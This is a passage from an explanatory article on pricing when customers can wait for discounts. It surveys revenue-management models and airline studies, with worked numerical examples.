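Prices may also rise for reasons unrelated to patience. Fares tend to rise in the last days before a flight, which a simple model of waiting doesn't predict. Board and Skrzypacz (2013), in *Revenue Management with Forward-Looking Buyers*, suggest that people who start looking close to departure tend to value the trip more. A traveller who expects fares to rise has little reason to wait. Prices can also rise when a product, such as software, improves as more people use it. Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2017), in *Strategic Dynamic Pricing with Network Effects*, proved that a seller who can commit should never lower the price of such a product over time, because later buyers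 get a better product.

Shops with no final selling date often hold regular sales, which can also be the best response to patient customers. *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Time-Varying Valuations* (Araman and Fayad, 2020) describes a 1984 study by John Conlisk and colleagues of a shop that continually gains new customers, some with high values and some with low ones. Low-value customers accumulate while the price is high. The shop lowers its price in steps until it is worth selling to them, then raises it and starts again. Araman and Fayad showed that, for a seller who commits to its prices, repeating cycles remain optimal even if customers' values change while they wait, although the price within a cycle may then rise instead of fall.

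### When waiting raises profit

Board and Skrzypacz concluded that a seller earns more from strategic customers than from myopic ones, which seems to contradict the two-period example. In their model, the seller has a fixed number of items to sell by a deadline and commits to a selling method at the start. Buyers arrive at random, prefer to buy sooner and can wait. The seller may use any method, including auctions, coupons for early arrivals and prices that depend on what other waiting buyers report about themselves.

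The seller does best by selling, at each moment, to the highest-value buyer present if that buyer's value exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff depends only on the time and stock remaining, not on how many people are waiting or how much they would pay. The seller therefore doesn't need to ask buyers anything. It can post a price that makes a buyer at the cutoff indifferent between buying and waiting, and hold an auction for the last item at the deadline.

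For one item and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff x before the deadline satisfies

r(2x − 1) = λ(1 − x)².

Here r is the interest rate and λ is the average number of buyers who arrive during the season. The left side is the cost of delaying a sale to the cutoff buyer, and the right side is the expected gain from a better buyer arriving. Both sides allow for the discount that keener buyers could get by acting less keen. In Board and Skrzypacz's numerical example, λ is 5 and r is 1/16, so the cutoff is exactly 0.9.

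The price p then follows

dp/dt = −(x − p)(λ(1 − x) + r).

The price has to fall fast enough to compensate the cutoff buyer for the delay and the chance that a new arrival takes the item. With these numbers, the price starts at about 0.80 and gradually falls to 0.73. If nobody has bought by the deadline, the seller holds an auction with a minimum price of 0.50.

| One item, five buyers on average | Strategic buyers | Myopic buyers |
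|---|---|---|
| Opening price | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Chance of selling the item | 92% | 81% |
| Expected revenue, discounted | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The seller earns about 11% more from strategic buyers. More than half of its sales to them happen at the deadline, because most buyers have values below 0.9 and wait for the auction.

Two assumptions explain the disagreement with the two-period example. First, Board and Skrzypacz's seller commits to keeping its cutoff at 0.9 until the deadline, however many people are waiting, and buyers believe it. Second, their myopic buyers leave for good if they don't buy immediately, whereas those in the two-period example are still there when the price falls. Board and Skrzypacz's seller thus loses myopic buyers whom it would later have been glad to serve, but keeps those who are willing to wait. Comparing the two kinds of buyer therefore combines the seller's gain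 from customers who come back with its loss from customers who time their purchases.

The cost of waiting to the seller is clearer when prices stay fixed. Board and Skrzypacz cite a study of women's coats by Soysal and Krishnamurthi, which found that the retailer's profit would be 9% higher at the same prices if it had no strategic customers. A seller gains from customers' waiting only if it has designed its prices with that waiting in mind.

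Board and Skrzypacz argue that commitment is reasonable for airlines and retailers that automate a pricing scheme and use it repeatedly. They also point out that their result gives an upper limit on what a seller without commitment could earn. The simple rule for the cutoff holds only if buyers stay until the end. If some leave at random, the best cutoff depends on who is waiting, and posted prices are no longer enough.

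### What customers need to know

Equilibrium models assume that customers know a great deal. For example, Liu and Zhang (2013) assume in *Dynamic Pricing Competition with Strategic Customers* that customers correctly predict the prices of competing firms. In the two-period example, a customer who sees a first price of 0.45 has to work out that the second will be 0.375. To do that, the customer must know how other customers' values are distributed, how those customers will respond, and which second price will then be most profitable for the seller.

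Anton Kleywegt, who helped develop the theory of spiral-down, argued in *Dynamic Pricing with Buyer Learning* (2006) that traditional pricing models underestimate how carefully buyers think, but equilibrium models overestimate it. Buyers may lack the data and computing power to work out a complicated pricing policy, and the task is even harder if the seller uses shortcuts that buyers don't know about. The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied set its prices partly from inflated forecasts and outdated fare menus, which no traveller could have deduced.

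Customers can instead learn from experience, but this may not lead them to the equilibrium. Suppose the seller in the two-period example has been charging 0.625 and then 0.3125, and now switches to the equilibrium opening price of 0.45. Customers still expect 0.3125 later, so none buys early. The seller then charges 0.5, because everyone is still in the market. If customers expect 0.5 the following season, everyone with a value above 0.45 buys early, and the seller cuts the price to 0.225 for the rest. Customers who always expect last season's second price to return will alternate between these two mistakes forever. If they average over all past seasons, their forecast settles at the correct price of 0.375.

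Kleywegt proposed studying buyers who learn something simpler than the whole policy, such as the chance that a product will still be available later. Each buyer estimates that chance from past attempts to buy and treats it as fixed. But it depends on how many other buyers wait, and they are revising their own estimates too, so the buyers are making the same mistake as the spiralling airline. Kleywegt asked whether these estimates converge, and whether they converge to the equilibrium that fully informed buyers would reach.

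There may be more than one equilibrium. In an example by Liu and van Ryzin, a shop charges 1 in the first period and 0.2 in the second, and has enough stock for three quarters of its customers. The customers dislike risk, and their values range from 0 to 2. If they all expect the shop to sell out, everyone willing to pay 1 buys early, and the shop does sell out. If they expect a 72% chance of finding the item later, only 13% buy early, and the chance is indeed 72%. Liu and van Ryzin call this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A third equilibrium is possible with the same prices and stock, in which nobody buys early and about 76% of those who want the item later get it.

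Suppose that each season these customers expect the previous season's availability. If they first expect a 70% chance of availability, slightly more of them buy early than in the 72% case, so fewer items remain than they expected. Their estimate then falls every season and is close to zero after ten. If they start at 75%, nobody buys early, and their estimate moves to 76% and stays there. With the same customers, prices and stock, the shop earns 0.75 per customer after a start at 70% and 0.15 after a start at 75%.

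## What sellers do about waiting, and when it backfires

Sellers can discourage waiting by promising steady prices, limiting stock, making discounts less attractive, or refunding the difference to early buyers if the price later drops. With each method, the seller gives up some revenue or flexibility.

### Prices that never fall

A steady price gives customers no reason to wait if they believe it will last. Liu and van Ryzin argue that a shop that sells season after season can keep its price steady, because customers who see it break a promise will wait in future. In the two-period example, breaking a promise to hold the price at 0.5 gains the seller 0.05 once, then costs it 0.025 in every later season. The seller should therefore keep its promise if it values each season's revenue at two thirds or more of the previous season's.

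A shop can also commit to prices that fall. Filene's Basement, an American department store, marked its goods down on a fixed schedule, from 25% off to 75% off after four weeks. Customers knew how much they would save by waiting, and only the risk of a sell-out discouraged them from waiting.

Chen and Farias (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Customers*, looked for prices that would discourage waiting without a model of how customers forecast. They limit how far the price may be expected to fall. If pₜ is the price now and pₛ is the price at a later time s, the seller must ensure that

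E[max(pₜ − pₛ, 0)] ≤ θ(s − t).

The left side is the expected price cut, given what has happened so far. On the right, θ is the lowest cost per unit of time to any customer of watching prices. A customer who waits therefore expects to save no more than the cost of watching, and the item loses value to them in the meantime. If the other customers either buy or leave on arrival, each customer does best to do the same. A seller who doesn't know θ can set it to zero, which means the price can never fall while stock remains.

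In Chen and Farias's simplest policy, the price jumps after each sale, as it does in Gallego and van Ryzin's best policy for myopic customers, but it never falls between sales. The seller solves the standard problem for myopic customers as if there were no deadline, discounting future revenue at a rate of 1/(1.42T), where T is the length of the season. This gives a price for each level of remaining stock. To calculate these prices, the seller needs the rate at which customers arrive and the distribution of their values, but not their patience or their costs of watching prices.

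The policy's expected revenue is at least 0.29 times that of the best possible selling method, which may include auctions and lotteries, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 71%. The published abstract's phrase "at least within 29%" could be misread as a loss of at most 29%. The theorem assumes that customers arrive at random, that their values don't depend on how quickly those values decline, and that the distribution of values meets a standard technical condition.

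Typical results may be much better. In simulations with ten customers arriving on average, Chen and Farias's policy earned at least 79% of the theoretical maximum with one item to sell and 93% with four, after they tuned the discount rate. They compared it with an end-of-season auction, which is the best method if customers lose nothing by waiting. When customers lost very little by waiting, the auction earned up to 15% more than the policy. When they lost a moderate amount, the auction earned about half as much as the policy with one item and less than a third as much with four.

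A single price throughout the season also satisfies their constraint. Chen and Farias, in *On the Efficacy of Static Prices for Revenue Management*, proved that the best such price earns at least 63.2% of the maximum revenue for a broad class of strategic customers, and close to all of it when stock and demand are large. Caldentey, Liu and Lobel studied a seller who knows only the range of customers' possible values and wants to limit its worst-case loss. They found that if such a seller can't tell whether customers are myopic, it should price as if they are strategic.

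### Running short on purpose

Sellers can keep the later price cut but make customers doubt that they will get the item if they wait. Liu and van Ryzin quote a vice president of the clothing chain Zara, who described the message to customers as "you better get it today because you might not find it tomorrow".

Suppose a coat costs $70 now and will cost $40 in the sale, and a customer values it at v either way. Buying now gains v − 70. Waiting gains v − 40 if the coat is still there and nothing otherwise. A customer who is indifferent to risk stops waiting once the chance of a sell-out reaches

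(70 − 40)/(v − 40),

which is the price cut divided by the gain from buying in the sale. A cautious customer needs less of a threat. The last column assumes that satisfaction grows with the square root of the gain, so that doubling the gain raises satisfaction by only about 41%.

| Value of the coat | Gain from buying now | Gain from buying in the sale | Sell-out risk that ends waiting, indifferent to risk | Sell-out risk that ends waiting, cautious |
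|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $10 | $40 | 75% | 50% |
| $100 | $30 | $60 | 50% | 29% |
| $150 | $80 | $110 | 27% | 15% |
| $200 | $130 | $160 | 19% | 10% |

This threat costs the seller money, because it has to turn away customers in the sale. Suppose customers' values range evenly from $0 to $200 and stock costs nothing. If customers are indifferent to risk, the shop earns $45.50 per customer by holding no sale, $41 by stocking enough for half of those who wait, and $32 by stocking enough for everyone. Liu and van Ryzin also found that when customers are indifferent to risk, creating a shortage is never the most profitable choice. In their model, the shop should instead sell at a single price, either high or low.

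When customers are cautious, a seller can earn more by creating some shortage. In the coat example, the shop earns about $46.40 by stocking enough for 30% of those who wait. If it can also choose its prices, it should charge about $104 and then $73, and stock enough for roughly 40% of those who wait. That earns about $52.20 per customer, only about 4% more than the $50 it would earn from the best single price.

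Competition makes deliberate shortage harder to sustain, because a customer who finds one shop sold out can try another. Liu and van Ryzin proved that deliberate shortage stops working once enough firms compete.

Whether keeping stock short pays also depends on what customers believe about availability. *Strategic Capacity Rationing when Customers Learn* (Liu and van Ryzin, 2011) models customers who estimate availability from past seasons, and a shop that chooses its stock each season with this in mind. If customers start with low enough expectations, the shop does best to keep stock short, and customers learn to buy early. If they start with high expectations, teaching them otherwise costs too much, and the shop ends up selling everything at the low price. *Strategic Capacity Management When Customers Have Boundedly Rational Expectations* considers customers who rely on anecdotes about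 availability. In the simplest version, deliberate shortage never pays, whatever the customers' attitude to risk. A customer who goes by a single story believes either that the item will be there or that it won't, and so sees little risk to be cautious about.

### Ordering less and restocking quickly

In *Purchasing, Pricing, and Quick Response in the Presence of Strategic Consumers* (2009), Cachon and Swinney studied a shop that orders stock before it knows demand and later decides how far to cut the price. Some customers always buy at full price, some buy only at clearance prices, and the rest are strategic. The strategic customers expect to find the item later but don't know how far its price will fall. The shop makes a deep cut only when it has ordered too much, so a smaller order makes waiting less attractive.

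Fast restocking lets a shop order less at first without losing many sales. Suppose a jacket costs the shop $25 and sells for $70, or $15 in a clearance. A strategic customer gains $20 by buying now. The most patient would gain $50 in a clearance, so they wait if the chance of one is above 40%. A shop that can order only once loses $45 on each missed sale and $10 on each leftover jacket. If it ignores waiting, it orders enough to have leftovers 82% of the time (45/55). If it can reorder at $30 once it sees demand, each jacket it is short at first costs only $5 extra, and its best first order leaves a surplus 33% of the time (5/15). That is below 40%, so every strategic customer buys at full price.

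In general, this happens when

(gain now)/(largest gain in a clearance) ≥ (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ − s),

where c₁ is the cost of the first order, c₂ is the cost of the rushed one and s is the clearance price. Unlike deliberate shortage, fast restocking can make the item easier to find while still discouraging waiting. But the shop pays more for rushed goods. Cachon and Swinney note that Zara made much of its clothing in Europe, where labour cost more than in Asia, and often shipped it by air. It made only 15% to 20% of its sales at reduced prices, compared with 30% to 40% for similar European chains.

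Cachon and Swinney calculated results for 840 combinations of costs, demand and customer behaviour in which some customers would otherwise have waited. On average, fast restocking was worth 67% more when a shop's full-price customers were all strategic than when they were all myopic. When all customers were strategic, a shop without fast restocking that assumed they were myopic lost about 16% of its profit on average, and 90% in the worst case.

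They also tested a promise never to mark down. It raised profit in fewer than 8% of cases without fast restocking and in about 20% with it. Strategic customers then buy at full price, but the shop is left with unsold stock whenever demand is weak. Without fast restocking, the promise raised profit only when profit margins were high and leftovers cost little. Aviv and Pazgal had found that announcing discounts in advance generally helps, but in their model the seller starts with a fixed stock. Cachon and Swinney's shop can discourage waiting by ordering cautiously, so it gains less from a promise about prices.

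### Refunding later price cuts

Some shops promise to refund the difference if they cut the price soon after a purchase. In the two-period example, an early buyer gains v − p₁ immediately and receives a refund worth 0.8(p₁ − p₂) in today's money. A buyer who waits gains 0.8(v − p₂). Buying early is better by 0.2(v − p₁), so everyone who values the item above p₁ buys immediately, whatever later price they expect.

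The refund also removes the seller's temptation to cut the price. Suppose half the customers buy at 0.5. A cut to 0.25 would bring in 0.0625 from new buyers but cost 0.125 in refunds, so the seller keeps the price at 0.5 and earns 0.25, as much as with full commitment. Customers only need to trust the seller to pay the refund. But if many buyers don't notice price cuts or don't bother to claim the refund, cutting the price becomes profitable again, and a customer who expects to forget to claim has a reason to wait.

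Refunds are more costly for a seller who is still learning what customers will pay. Feng, Zhu and Jasin (2022), in *Phase Transitions in Learning and Earning under Price Protection Guarantee*, studied a seller who tries out prices over T periods and refunds any cut made within M periods of a purchase. They measured its regret, the revenue it loses compared with charging the best fixed price from the start. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the lowest achievable regret is

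√T + min(M, T^(2/3)).

With a million periods, a refund guarantee lasting up to about 1,000 periods makes little difference to this loss. Beyond that, the loss grows with the guarantee's length until about 10,000 periods, then levels off. Standard learning algorithms can do much worse, losing a fixed share of revenue however long they run, because they keep switching between prices and a return to a lower one can trigger refunds to recent buyers. Feng and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by testing prices in long blocks. The customers in their model don't look ahead, so these results show only what the guarantee costs the seller and leave out any benefit from customers waiting less.

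### Vague and irregular discounts

Airlines and hotels sometimes sell leftover seats and rooms through websites like Hotwire, which hide details such as the company's name or the departure time until the customer has paid. Suppose a traveller values a morning flight at $200 and an evening flight at $120. A morning ticket costs $130 now, so the traveller would gain $70 by buying it. If the airline will later sell morning seats openly at $100, the traveller expects to gain $100 by waiting, and so waits. If the airline will instead hide the departure time, and the $100 ticket is equally likely to be for either flight, the ticket is worth $160 on average. The traveller then expects to gain only $60 by waiting, and so buys now.

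Selling seats without naming the airline works only if travellers care which flight they get. Jerath, Netessine and Veeraraghavan (2010), in *Revenue Management with Strategic Customers*, compared these hidden sales with open last-minute discounts in a model of competing firms. Open discounts earned more when customers valued travel highly or saw little difference between the firms. Hidden sales also worked less well if one firm had more seats to fill than the other, because customers could guess whose ticket they were buying.

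Sellers can use regular sales to profit from customers' waiting instead of preventing it. Suppose each week brings one customer who values an item at $10 and won't wait, and another who values it at $6 and will wait up to three weeks. A constant price of $10 earns $10 a week, and a constant price of $6 earns $12. Charging $10 for three weeks and $6 in the fourth earns an average of $15 a week, because the $6 customers from all four weeks buy in the sale. If the $10 customers will also wait three weeks, everyone buys in the sale and revenue falls back to $12 a week.

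In *Intertemporal Price Discrimination* (2015), Omar Besbes and Ilan Lobel studied customers who arrive steadily, know the seller's prices in advance, and can differ in any way in how much they are willing to pay and how long they will wait. They proved that the seller can always do best by repeating a cycle of prices no longer than twice the longest time any customer will wait. The best cycle typically has small discounts throughout, a larger one halfway and the largest at the end. So lowering prices steadily within each cycle, as in the shop that John Conlisk and colleagues studied, is not always best.

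Customers who want an irregular discount have to keep checking for it. If a $30 discount is available on one visit in ten, a customer needs ten visits on average to get it, so waiting is worthwhile only if each visit costs them less than $3. In a study of an online retailer, Moon and colleagues estimated that cost at $2 to $25 per visit, so discounts like this would deter many customers from waiting, but not all.

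### When customers choose whether to be strategic

All the methods described so far take the number of strategic customers as given. Aflaki and colleagues instead let customers choose whether to be strategic, and showed that committing to future prices can then lower profit.

*Implications of Consumer Behavior in Retail Operations* (Aflaki, 2017) sets out an early version of the model. It matches the two-period example, except that only customers discount the second period. Every customer starts out myopic and can become strategic at a cost k, which covers working out when to buy, watching for the price cut and coming back. Customers correctly estimate how much they would gain from being strategic, perhaps from past shopping, but must incur k to act on it.

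Only customers with values somewhat above the opening price choose to become strategic. Those with higher values lose too much by delaying, and those with lower values will buy late anyway. If many customers would become strategic, the seller has to decide whether to lower the opening price to discourage them. At intermediate values of k, the seller lowers it just enough that no customer becomes strategic. Both prices are then lower than they would be for customers who could never become strategic. In the usual model, where all customers are strategic from the start, the second price would be higher.

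The following results come from Aflaki's formulas, with customers discounting the second period by a factor of 0.8.

| Pricing | Cost of being strategic | First price | Second price | Customers who become strategic | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0 | 0.514 | 0.429 | 34% | 0.257 |
| Commitment | 0 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 21% | 0.263 |
| No commitment | 0.1 | 0.529 | 0.357 | 19% | 0.279 |
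| Commitment | 0.1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0% | 0.301 |

At either cost, the seller earns more by committing to a second price, because a higher second price makes waiting less attractive. This is the usual argument for commitment. But announcing the price also saves customers the effort of predicting it. If the announcement reduces the cost of being strategic from 0.1 to 0, the share of customers who become strategic rises from 19% to 21%, and profit falls by about 6%, from 0.279 to 0.263.

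The two arguments differ only in whether they assume the seller's pricing method affects the cost of being strategic. Earlier models leave that cost out, so it is zero whether or not the seller commits to future prices. Aflaki and colleagues assume it is lower when customers know the future price. Cachon and Swinney's separate objection to commitment depends on uncertain demand, whereas the seller in Aflaki and colleagues' model knows demand exactly.

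A small difference in cost can be enough to make commitment backfire. If being strategic costs customers nothing once the seller has announced its prices, the seller does better without commitment when the cost would otherwise exceed about 3.6% of the item's value to the keenest customer. If that value is $100, the threshold is $3.60, near the lower end of Moon and colleagues' estimates for a single visit. But the argument depends on how far announcing prices would reduce the cost, and those estimates don't measure that. Aflaki points out that Filene's Basement struggled in the 2000s, closed its stores in 2011 and returned online in 2015 without its automatic markdowns. This is weak evidence, because a department store can fail for many other reasons.

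A seller hurt by a low cost of being strategic may want to raise it, for example with complicated offers or unpredictable markdowns. This can also help customers. Suppose customers discount future gains by a factor of 0.9, and the cost rises from zero to about 0.24, the lowest level at which nobody becomes strategic. By Aflaki's formulas, profit rises from 0.252 to 0.318, and customers' total gain from 0.132 to 0.144. The second price falls from 0.458 to 0.262, which helps customers who value the product less, while those who value it most pay slightly more. Aflaki suggests that this may help explain the success of chains such as Zara and H&M, but doesn't test the idea on sales data.

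The benefit depends on waiting being burdensome enough that nobody does it. In *Optimal Pricing Schemes for Identical Items with Time-Sensitive Buyers*, Liu, Shan and Wang (2023) studied discounts that customers earn by spending time, like the complicated vouchers at China's Double 11 shopping festival. Such schemes can raise revenue if the customers who value the item most also value their time most. But some customers do spend the time, and the time they waste can be worth far more than the seller's entire revenue.

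## How many airline travellers wait

Discouraging customers from waiting is worth the cost only if enough of them wait. In *Are Consumers Strategic?*, Li, Granados and Netessine (2014) estimated the share of airline travellers who are strategic in different markets, each a pair of cities. The share was below 5.2% in a quarter of markets and above 19.2% in another quarter. A University of Michigan press release about the research, *Outsmarting the airlines on price could get harder*, mistakenly gave 5.2% to 19.2% as the share of all airline customers who are strategic.

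A booking record doesn't show whether the traveller saw an earlier fare and waited, so any estimate of how many travellers wait depends on a model of how people decide. An earlier version of the study, with its full working, is in Li's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Empirical Studies Of Revenue Management Practices*.

### Matching bookings to fares

Li collected fares from four travel websites, including Expedia and Orbitz, for 45 departure dates in spring 2005. For each departure date, the data include the lowest return fares posted on every day of the previous three months. The bookings came from the reservation networks that travel agents use, which handled 50% to 70% of US ticket sales. The booking records don't include the price paid, so Li matched them to the posted fares by market, departure date and booking date. The combined data cover 111 markets, with 5.9 million booking records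 and 4.5 million fare records.

Li combined all the airlines in each market and grouped the data by week. From one week to the next, the average lowest fare fell 39.5% of the time and rose 51.2%. Until the last three weeks before departure, it fell 41% to 50% of the time, so a traveller who waited a week had a fair chance of paying less. Between the last two weeks, it fell only 3.5% of the time.

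In the model, a share θ of travellers are strategic. Myopic travellers decide when they arrive, and those who don't buy never come back. Strategic travellers can wait one week and then buy if the new fare suits them. Let qₜ(p) be the number of people arriving in week t who would buy at fare p, and let zₜ be 1 if strategic travellers wait that week and 0 if they don't. Sales in week t are then

dₜ = (1 − θzₜ) × qₜ(pₜ) + θzₜ₋₁ × qₜ₋₁(pₜ).

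The first term is sales to new arrivals, minus those who wait. The second is sales to people who waited from the week before.

Suppose that on one route, 100 of each week's new customers would buy at $300 and 120 would buy at $250. The fare drops to $250 in week 3 only, and strategic travellers anticipate this.

| Week | Fare | Sales if nobody is strategic | Sales if 10% are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
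| 1 | $300 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | $300 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | $250 | 120 | 132 |
| 4 | $300 | 100 | 100 |

Higher sales in week 3 alone don't prove that anyone waited, because a lower fare attracts more buyers anyway. Li therefore estimates the ordinary response to fares using periods when fares keep rising, because strategic and myopic travellers behave alike in those periods. Li then estimates the share of strategic travellers from what this response can't explain, which here is the 10 missing sales in week 2 and the 12 extra sales in week 3.

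A dip in sales before a fare cut may be the cause of the cut. If a flight sells badly, the airline's software may lower the fare even though nobody was waiting. Li allows for some departure dates being more popular than others and for weak demand that carries over from one week to the next. But a random shortfall in one week can still prompt a cut in the next, and the model could wrongly count part of that shortfall as waiting. Such shortfalls must be common, because the data contain only about six passengers a week for each market and departure date. The extra sales after a cut are better evidence of waiting, since people missing from one week's sales by chance won't turn up to buy in the next.

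### Why the assumed forecasting skill matters

Li made three alternative assumptions about how well strategic travellers forecast fares. With perfect foresight, they know next week's fare exactly. Under what Li calls weak-form rational expectations, they forecast from past fares and the departure date. Under the strong form, they also account for how airlines adjust fares as bookings come in. In both forms, individual travellers can be wrong, but their forecasts as a group have the right distribution.

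The choice of assumption made a large difference in a leisure market with flights to Orlando, Florida.

| Assumed forecasting skill | Estimated strategic share | 95% confidence interval | Variation in bookings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 5.2% | 0.1% to 12.2% | 39% |
| Strong-form rational expectations | 29.2% | 15.1% to 54.1% | 41% |
| Weak-form rational expectations | 38.5% | 19.8% to 39.4% | 42% |

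The estimates differ because bookings show roughly how many purchases moved from one week to another, but not how many people would have waited if they had forecast fares correctly. Suppose 100 sales are expected before a fare cut and only 90 are made. If every strategic traveller foresaw the cut, 10% of travellers are strategic. If only 40% of them foresaw it, 25% are. Travellers who forecast badly also sometimes wait when the fare is about to rise, which makes the weeks before cuts stand out less and raises the estimate further.

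Li acknowledges that perfect foresight is unrealistic, but the bookings give little help in choosing between the assumptions, because all three versions of the model fit them about equally well. The choice may not matter much for an airline's current revenue, since each version describes a similar amount of shifted demand. It matters more for predicting what would happen if travellers got better forecasts, for example from fare-prediction services. Better forecasts would change nothing if 5% of travellers are strategic and already forecast perfectly, but they could shift many more purchases if 38% are strategic and often guess wrong.

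Assumptions about travellers' forecasting skill affected the estimates less in a business market with flights to Atlanta, Georgia. Li allowed strategic and myopic travellers to differ in price sensitivity, and estimated the strategic share at the fares actually charged. The estimates ranged from 2.6% to 4.8% under the three assumptions, and every confidence interval included zero. In the Orlando market, the same method gave 3.8% with perfect foresight and 35.1% with weak-form expectations.

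Across all 111 markets, the average share of strategic travellers under strong-form expectations was 24% if both kinds of traveller were equally sensitive to price, and 17% if their sensitivity could differ. The estimate was statistically significant in only about half of the markets. Li's headline range of 4.9% to 44.9% seems much wider than the published one partly because it covers the middle 90% of markets, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, instead of the middle half.

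Li and colleagues found more strategic travellers on shorter trips with attractive alternatives. Most strategic travellers started looking either at the beginning of the booking period or close to departure. The evidence for those who started late is probably weaker, because the method relies on fare cuts and the dissertation's data contain few near departure.

### Two effects on revenue

To find out what waiting costs airlines, Li simulated the Orlando and Atlanta markets with only myopic travellers and then with only strategic ones. In place of the airlines' pricing systems, Li used an equation, fitted to past fares, that predicted each week's fare mainly from the previous fare, the opening fare and the number of bookings so far. Li also simulated airlines that never lower their fares. They calculate next week's fare as usual but keep the current one if it is higher.

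The ranges below cover perfect foresight and strong-form rational expectations.

| Change | Result | Leisure market (Orlando) | Business market (Atlanta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers strategic instead of myopic | Tickets sold | +0.9% to +4.4% | +0.3% to +1.6% |
| | Average fare paid | −0.6% to −2.8% | −0.7% to −2.5% |
| | Revenue | +0.2% to +1.4% | −0.4% to −1.0% |
| Fares that never fall instead of current fares | Tickets sold | −11.0% to −12.5% | −2.7% to −3.6% |
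| | Average fare paid | +9.6% to +10.1% | +6.4% to +6.7% |
| | Revenue | −2.4% to −3.7% | +2.9% to +3.6% |

Waiting affects revenue in two opposing ways. The price-reduction effect is that people who would have paid a high fare pay a lower one. The demand-increasing effect is that more people buy, both because fares are lower and because those who found the fare too high check again later.

Suppose the fare is $300 this week and $240 next week. One traveller would pay up to $350 and another up to $260. If both are myopic, the first buys at $300 and the second leaves, so the airline earns $300. If both are strategic, they wait and pay $240 each, and the airline earns $480. Now suppose there are five travellers willing to pay $350 and only one willing to pay $260. The airline earns $1,500 if all are myopic but $1,440 if all are strategic. In this example, waiting lowers the airline's revenue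 once high-value travellers outnumber the others by more than four to one, and such a mix is more likely on business routes.

The gain from waiting in leisure markets depends on the assumption, which Board and Skrzypacz also made, that myopic customers who reject a price never look again. If these customers sometimes came back by chance, the airline would get some of the extra sales anyway, and waiting would look worse for revenue.

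Across all 111 markets, making every traveller strategic changed revenue by a median of −0.8% with perfect foresight and −0.1% with strong-form expectations. In 90% of markets, the change was between −2.7% and +1.0% in the first case and between −1.0% and +0.8% in the second. Revenue tended to fall more in markets with more full-fare tickets, but the correlations were weak (−0.37 and −0.22).

These losses are much smaller than those in theoretical models. In Aviv and Pazgal's model, for example, the loss is up to 20%, but customers there value the product less over time, which gives the seller good reason to cut the price. Airline fares go up and down and then rise sharply, and Li's travellers can wait only a week. The simulations also keep the pricing equation fixed, so they leave out any further loss if airlines refitted their demand forecasts to bookings distorted by waiting, as in the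 spiral-down effect.

A rule that fares never fall raised revenue by a median of about 3% across the markets, but little of this gain can come from stopping people from waiting. In the Atlanta market, revenue with the estimated share of strategic travellers was within 0.04% of revenue with none, so eliminating waiting would gain almost nothing. Most of the gain must come from charging more. The rule raised posted fares by about 9% and put off few business travellers. This fits with Hortaçsu and colleagues' finding that one large airline's system tended to sell seats too cheaply. Li's test assumes that every airline in the market follows the rule, so it doesn't show what one airline would gain by adopting it alone.

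In the published version, Li and colleagues still concluded that a commitment to never lower fares is more likely to help in business markets and may reduce revenue in leisure ones. They also found larger benefits on shorter and more expensive routes, and where fewer people used the internet.

### Waiting to find out whether one can travel

Travellers may also wait because their plans are uncertain. Lazarev (2011), in *The Welfare Effects of Intertemporal Price Discrimination*, built a model in which all travellers look ahead and know what fares to expect. They know how much they want the trip, but something may prevent them from going. If they wait, they learn more about whether they can go, but they may pay a higher fare.

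Suppose a traveller can buy a non-refundable ticket for $80 today, and there is a 10% chance that their plans will fall through by next week. If they wait, they buy a ticket only if the trip is still on, so waiting costs less on average as long as next week's fare is below about $89. This traveller might wait even if the fare is certain to rise, whereas Li's strategic travellers wait only when they expect it to fall.

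Lazarev applied the model to 76 US routes served by a single airline, for departures between October 2010 and June 2011. The selling season was divided into five periods based on common deadlines for cheaper fares, such as 14 or 7 days before departure. Outside the holidays, the estimated chance of having to cancel was about 10% per period for leisure travellers and 12% for business travellers. About 83% of business travellers began looking in the last week, but many leisure travellers began at least six weeks ahead.

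Lazarev's model assumes that every traveller looks ahead, so it can't estimate how many do. Lazarev used it to measure welfare, the combined benefit to travellers and the airline. The existing fares achieved 79% of the greatest possible welfare. Some of the loss came from the airline's market power, and some from selling seats to people who valued them less than others who went without.

Lazarev then simulated a market in which people could freely resell tickets. Traders would buy cheap tickets early and sell them later, so the airline would have to charge the same fare throughout, which would be $118 on a typical route. Leisure travellers, who had paid $77 on average, would buy 10% fewer tickets and lose 16% of their benefit. Business travellers, who had paid $382, would buy about 50% more, and their benefit would almost double. The airline's profit would fall by 28%, but total welfare would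 rise by 12%. Abolishing cancellation fees without allowing resale would raise welfare by less than 1%.

### Assuming that nobody waits

Williams (2022), in *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing*, assumes instead that travellers do not wait. They know their plans when they enter the market, look at that day's fare, and either buy or leave for good. As in Gallego and van Ryzin's model, demand is uncertain and the airline adjusts the fare according to the time and seats left, but here it does so once a day.

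The 2021 working paper by Williams covers more than 12,000 flights in 2012 and 2019, mainly on routes that only one airline flew nonstop. Williams inferred daily bookings from changes in the seat maps that airlines show to customers. On average, changing the fare daily earned the airline 7.6% more than setting one fare per flight. Travellers' total benefit was 6.3% lower, but overall welfare was about 1% higher. Leisure travellers gained from lower early fares, while business travellers paid more.

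Lazarev and Williams therefore disagree about whether a constant fare would raise total welfare. This may be partly because they make different assumptions about waiting, but they also treat scarce seats differently. Lazarev assumes that the airline knows total demand in advance and can carry any number of passengers at the same cost per person, so a constant fare never causes a flight to sell out too early. In Williams's simulations, 29% of flights sold out with a constant fare, compared with 19% when the fare changed daily. Daily changes kept seats available for people who booked late and helped to fill flights that were selling badly.

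Later airline studies have mostly continued to measure welfare rather than how many travellers wait. *Price Discrimination in International Airline Markets* (Aryal, Murry and Williams, 2021) found that current pricing achieved about 77% of the greatest possible welfare, close to Lazarev's figure for domestic routes. *Dynamic Price Competition* (Öry, Hortaçsu and Williams, 2022) studied competing US airlines and found that changing fares over time sold more seats but lowered welfare, unlike on Williams's single-airline routes. The estimates by Li and colleagues still seem to be the main airline estimates of waiting, although the dissertation's fares date from 2005, when travellers had fewer tools for following prices.

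### Do rising fares leave anything to wait for?

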